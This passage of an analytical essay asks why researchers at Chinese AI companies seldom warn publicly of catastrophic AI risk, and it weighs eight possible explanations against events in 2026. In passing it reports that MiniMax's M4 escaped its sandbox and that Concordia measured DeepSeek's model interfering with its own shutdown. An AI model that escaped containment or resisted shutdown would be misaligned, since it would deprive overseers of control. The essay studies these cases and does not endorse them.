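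But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were enough to alarm Bengio, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was already better at reasoning than the GPT-4 of March 2023. Chinese engineers have therefore had a model that strong for almost two years. The lag also doesn't explain why Yao and Zeng sound more worried than company engineers, since professors don't have better models than the people who build them.

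Xu isn't neutral either, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training AI. But he said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet demand, so he hardly needed to seek more orders. If Xu is right, Chinese companies should start to sound like American ones as their models catch up.

### Safety work from abroad

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers. He calls himself an outlier for thinking that they take AGI and recursive self-improvement seriously. In his view, they know about the danger but expect American laboratories to have dealt with the hard problems of alignment and security by the time they face it, and believe they can "piggyback on that work" (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*).

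A company that follows others' lead can use their published training methods and tests, but it can't rely on their test results, because evidence that one company's model is safe is no evidence about another's. The filters that American companies run on their own servers are also of little use to a company that releases its model's weights.

If Chorzempa is right, Chinese companies should do little original safety research and copy foreign rules when they need some. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy fits this well, since it covers the same four risks as the European code. But his account explains why safety teams are small better than it explains why few people at these companies warn of catastrophic risk. The two are linked indirectly, because people whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour find more of it and tell their colleagues, and several of the best-known Western warnings came from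 such people.

### Customers and factories

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that China's biggest AI policy of recent years is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. He said Americans judge every incident or mathematical breakthrough by whether it means AGI is close, while China's political leaders have no such conclusion in mind. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has made a similar contrast, and the South China Morning Post quotes him as saying that China is concentrating on "how to get things done" with AI. Chinese companies also face a lot of competition. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so a company that paused would soon lose customers.

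People who think of AI as a factory component will want it to be cheap and reliable, and may never ask what it would do if it were smarter than the factory's owner. But American companies want customers too, and commercial pressure doesn't always keep them quiet. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion from investors when Amodei called for a slowdown.

If this pressure were the main cause, the Chinese company least interested in quick profits should be the most outspoken. That company is DeepSeek, which has now published the most detailed policy. But in the leaked transcript of May 2026, Liang Wenfeng said he was giving up profit to improve his chance of building AGI. According to Chorzempa, Moonshot also names AGI as its goal. The focus on applications describes Huawei and the government better than it describes these start-ups.

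### What the state counts as safety

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay listing six principal risks from AI. They included a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that social stability came first, threatened by deepfakes and influence operations, and cyberattacks came second. Chen did not mention extinction. A company that followed his priorities would check its chatbot for forbidden political content and its servers for security flaws.

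Trust in the state's power may also make loss of control seem less frightening. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a simple hypothetical response to a rogue AI in Beijing, which is to cut its power, black out the internet and detain those responsible. That might stop a program running on Chinese machines, but not copies abroad, and people around the world have downloaded Chinese models.

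Limits on speech are harder to measure. Lawfare describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition on Beijing's subway in 2019 and later a proposed national system of online identity. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. However, she was criticising state surveillance, while a person who says that AI must stay under human control is agreeing with Xi Jinping.

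The case of Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, is more relevant. Liu worried about the censors, but his post was still online five days later, and Zhang found sympathetic coverage of it in the state-owned outlet Yicai. DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take the post down. Employees can evidently say a good deal, but they can't be sure in advance how much will be tolerated.

This explanation fits the table better than most others. A Tsinghua professor who advises the government has a recognised role in discussing national dangers, while an engineer has no such role and works for a company that needs regulators' goodwill. There seems to be no public case of the authorities punishing a company employee for warning about loss of control. This could mean that the authorities don't mind such warnings, or that employees are too cautious to give them.

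### Warnings as a tactic against China

Zhang describes a conversation in Seoul in the summer of 2026 with a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She explained Amodei's reasoning to him, which is that democracy is better than authoritarianism and AI may multiply national power, so democracies must stay ahead and should restrict China's access to chips. He was baffled and asked whether that was all. Zhang attributes the sincerity of such views partly to effective altruism. In her account, analysts in Beijing tend to miss this sincerity and look for a financial or political motive. Chinese technologists used to think they shared a practical outlook with their American counterparts, but many now suspect hostility to China.

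Chinese engineers have some grounds for suspecting Amodei's motives. In a September essay, he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and supported export controls on advanced chips, according to Global Times. The essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. A Chinese engineer who accepted all of it would have to accept that China should stay behind in AI, as well as the warning about danger. One analyst told the newspaper that those ahead in AI wanted to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers. Global Times is a state outlet and interviewed nobody who took the warnings at face value, but the timing and the export controls are real.

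Some Americans are suspicious as well. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Researchers at American companies have continued to speak out despite the president's opposition.

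Chinese readers had also been more receptive a few months earlier. In January 2026 Amodei published another long essay on the risks of advanced AI, and the popular WeChat account AI Era published an earnest and accurate summary the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites the summary as an example of how well such writing does in the Chinese technology press. Suspicion of American motives therefore explains the angry reaction of September better than the quiet of the preceding years. This explanation also implies that Chinese engineers would take the same warning more seriously from a Chinese source.

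### A slower and more physical AGI

In an essay excerpted by Thompson, Qian argues that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI developing gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while many Americans expect software to improve itself in a rapid loop.

An intelligence explosion is less plausible when AI systems have to test their improvements in the physical world. Suppose a system can test an improved version of itself in a day in software, but needs a month if it has to run robots in a factory. Ten rounds of improvement would take ten days in software and ten months in the factory, which would give people far more time to notice a problem.

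Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is equipped to build. China has a deep supply chain for robots but too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but is weaker in robotics. If she is right, the two pictures of AGI are less convincing as forecasts, and Chinese researchers may change their minds when they get more chips.

A gradual approach isn't necessarily safe either, because people could come to depend on AI systems one factory at a time and find it too costly to switch them off. A system that controls robots can also act physically on its own, whereas Hinton's disembodied AI has to persuade people to act for it.

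### The missing community

China has never had much of an effective altruist movement or a large rationalist community, the loose online network that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous Chinese user of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, argued in April 2023 that this was partly cultural. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), he or she wrote that the concept of effective altruism was "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset", and that people thought it childish to go to college to change the world. In a follow-up in May, *AI Safety in China* (Lao Mein, 2023), Lao Mein blamed the idea of altruism itself, and estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists.

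These are one person's impressions, and other users objected at once. One complained that the first post had almost no evidence. Another, who had lived in China until 2015, knew many young people there who wanted to do good for the world. Someone replying to the second post attributed nearly all the difference to language. Someone also mentioned Mozi, a fifth-century BC philosopher who judged decisions by their benefit or harm to society, which is similar to how effective altruists reason. Eight days after the second post, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the signers of the extinction statement.

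Lao Mein's observations suggest that the difference may have more to do with a lack of paid AI safety jobs than with culture or a lack of exposure to effective altruist philosophy. Co-workers who heard about AI risk didn't deny it or play it down. They found it interesting and said they might switch to a company that paid well for such work, then went back to their tasks. According to Lao Mein, the only group doing technical alignment research in China depended on its founder's own money. In the West, effective altruist donors had been funding such jobs since 2015.

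The community has since grown. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) lists several new projects that bring AI safety and rationalist writing to Chinese readers. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast, attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. If the lack of a community is the main cause, the number of company researchers who speak out should rise as these projects find readers and create jobs.

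### Who can afford to dissent

Hinton was 75, wealthy and famous when he left Google. A 28-year-old engineer who resigns in protest gives up much more and gets less attention. The leading Chinese start-ups are young (DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023), so they have had little time to produce anyone like Hinton. This explanation is the least documented of the eight and is based on a few people's careers.

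Part of the pattern comes from how the table classifies people. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhou Bowen belong in the university row because they had left their companies before they spoke about the risk. Hinton would also belong there if he had spoken a year later.

Wealth doesn't offer much protection in China either. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was one of the country's richest people when he criticised its financial regulators in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant. Social pressure may also matter. In an essay, alkjash thinks shame is the main way of enforcing good behaviour in China, which would discourage people from accusing an employer in public. However, the essay draws mostly on older emigrants and Chinese popular fiction.

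The weakness of this explanation is that Western dissenters are often not famous. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic reached a huge audience, though Coxon had no Turing Award. Seniority makes people more likely to believe a warning, but an open society also gives unknown people a chance to be heard.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese models improved greatly during 2026, and their agents began to misbehave as American ones had. Ma reports that MiniMax's M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known weakness and found a way out of its sandbox. These developments partly test the explanations, since it is no longer plausible that Chinese developers have nothing to fear.

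People at Chinese companies did say more, though mostly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), an essay by Jacques Thibodeau posted on LessWrong in November, reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement in public. Zhipu hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that the companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AI that matches people but have not absorbed the idea of superintelligence.

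This distinction would explain much of the difference. Someone who expects AI to stop at about human level will think of it as a very cheap employee and worry about jobs and who owns the AI, as Liu did. But that expectation is odd for a company that wants its models to train their successors. If a model as good as a human researcher can build a better one, AI will stop near human level only if something prevents further improvement. A shortage of chips might do so for a while.

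| Explanation | What 2026 should have brought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | More warnings as models improved | More disclosures, but no prominent warning of extinction |
| Safety work from abroad | Policies copied from the West | DeepSeek's policy resembles the European code |
| Customers and factories | Talk of products more than AGI | Several companies openly pursued AGI |
| State limits | Companies keep to official concerns | Broadly true |
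| Suspicion of American motives | Anger at American calls to slow down | True |
| Slower, physical AGI | Little interest in software that improves itself | Growing interest |
| Missing community | Little change while the community stayed small | Some change, with help from Concordia AI |
| Few senior dissenters | No resignation like Hinton's | None known |

The two explanations with the least support are the focus on applications and the belief in a slow, physical AGI, though both may have been true of Chinese companies a few years ago. The idea that Chinese models were too weak has some support, because DeepSeek and MiniMax disclosed dangers once their models were stronger. But they disclosed engineering problems with remedies, whereas Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down.

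The test is not clean because too much else happened in the same year. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Thibodeau cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slowing down. DeepSeek published its policy less than three weeks later. The article is unlikely to have prompted the policy, because a company would probably need more time to write 12 pages and set up a committee, and Concordia's tests must have started earlier. But the government was also drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, which gave every developer a reason to prepare.

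### How China came to take climate change seriously

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China's change of mind about climate change, which it once treated as other countries' concern, is a useful parallel. China was a founding member of the United Nations' climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its industry was growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Some commentators wrote of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back China's development, which sounds much like the complaints about Amodei.

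Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and their 2006 report found that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Leaders now had evidence of the danger from Chinese scientists and no longer had to trust foreign negotiators. Chan accepts that China also wanted clean energy because it imports so much oil and gas, but he argues that this cannot be the whole reason, since the country has abundant coal and is trying to use less of it.

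He thinks AI could follow a similar course, and that officials can act without believing AGI is near. Some early research of this kind exists. A team at Fudan University has tested whether models can copy themselves, and Concordia has measured how often DeepSeek's model interferes with its own shutdown. These results concern Chinese models and come from people working in China, and an engineer can check them without having an opinion of Anthropic.

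The parallel with climate change has limits. Scientists could measure droughts and failing harvests while there was still time to respond, but nobody can measure the damage from losing control of a superintelligence before it happens. China could also profit from addressing climate change by selling solar panels and electric cars. Safer AI agents might become a product too, and Huawei already lists agent security among its crucial technologies, but no industry profits from not building a technology.

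Time is another problem. China's own assessment came eighteen years after the climate panel was founded. The same interval from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit would end in 2041.

Chinese concern about climate change also didn't arise independently. Chinese scientists had been part of an international research effort since 1988, and their national study gave officials a local reason to believe something that was already widely known. Concern about AI risk could spread in China in the same way, even if no one there thought of it first. Chan also notes that public climate denial stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the government's five-year plan, and that censorship may have contributed. Chinese people's public statements can change quickly when the government's position does, whatever they privately think.

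### Voices that outsiders miss

Outsiders are likely to overlook an engineer's warning on WeChat, since they can miss even prominent ones. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told an audience in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom, ifeng reports. Two years earlier, Yao had told a large conference in Shanghai that humanity might be eliminated.

Differences in vocabulary add to the problem. Thorbecke cites Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Thompson mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help. Someone who searched only for "recursive self-improvement" would miss them. Liang's views on the subject became known outside DeepSeek only because someone leaked a transcript.

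AI researchers at Chinese and American companies could be equally likely to fear loss of control even if far fewer of the Chinese researchers say so publicly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies employ 10,000 AI researchers and Chinese companies 5,000, and that one in ten in each country has this fear. If one in 50 of the worried Americans speaks publicly, there will be 20 such voices. If only one in 1,000 of the worried Chinese researchers does, the expected number is 0.5, so there will most likely be none.

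It would be just as wrong to assume that many engineers are secretly afraid. Lao Mein's co-workers could speak freely to a colleague, and they were interested but not alarmed. Liu wrote very frankly, and he feared a monopoly. An anonymous Chinese-language survey of researchers inside Chinese companies would be better evidence than any number of public statements.

### Why China cannot stand in for a West without effective altruism

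Comparing Chinese and American companies can't isolate the effect of effective altruism, because the companies also differ in their models, chips, governments, ages and what their staff can safely say. The arguments about AI risk common in effective altruism also reached China, through Concordia and the Chinese editions of Bostrom and Russell.

Comparisons between Western companies hold more factors constant, and they provide some evidence that effective altruism contributed to fears of catastrophe. Meta and Anthropic operate under the same laws and recruit from the same universities. Anthropic's early staff had many links to effective altruism, and its people have warned about catastrophe far more than Meta's. But people who already feared catastrophe founded Anthropic and chose colleagues who agreed with them. Effective altruism may have caused their worry or may have brought together people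 who were already worried.

The causes also depend on one another. A public warning from inside a company requires an employee who is worried, who can speak without being ruined, and who has an audience. In the West, effective altruism helped with the first and third conditions by paying for research and providing listeners. Employees there were already free to speak, and they would have been working on the world's strongest models even if the movement had never existed. In China, fear of the authorities might have kept employees quiet even if the movement had been just as large.
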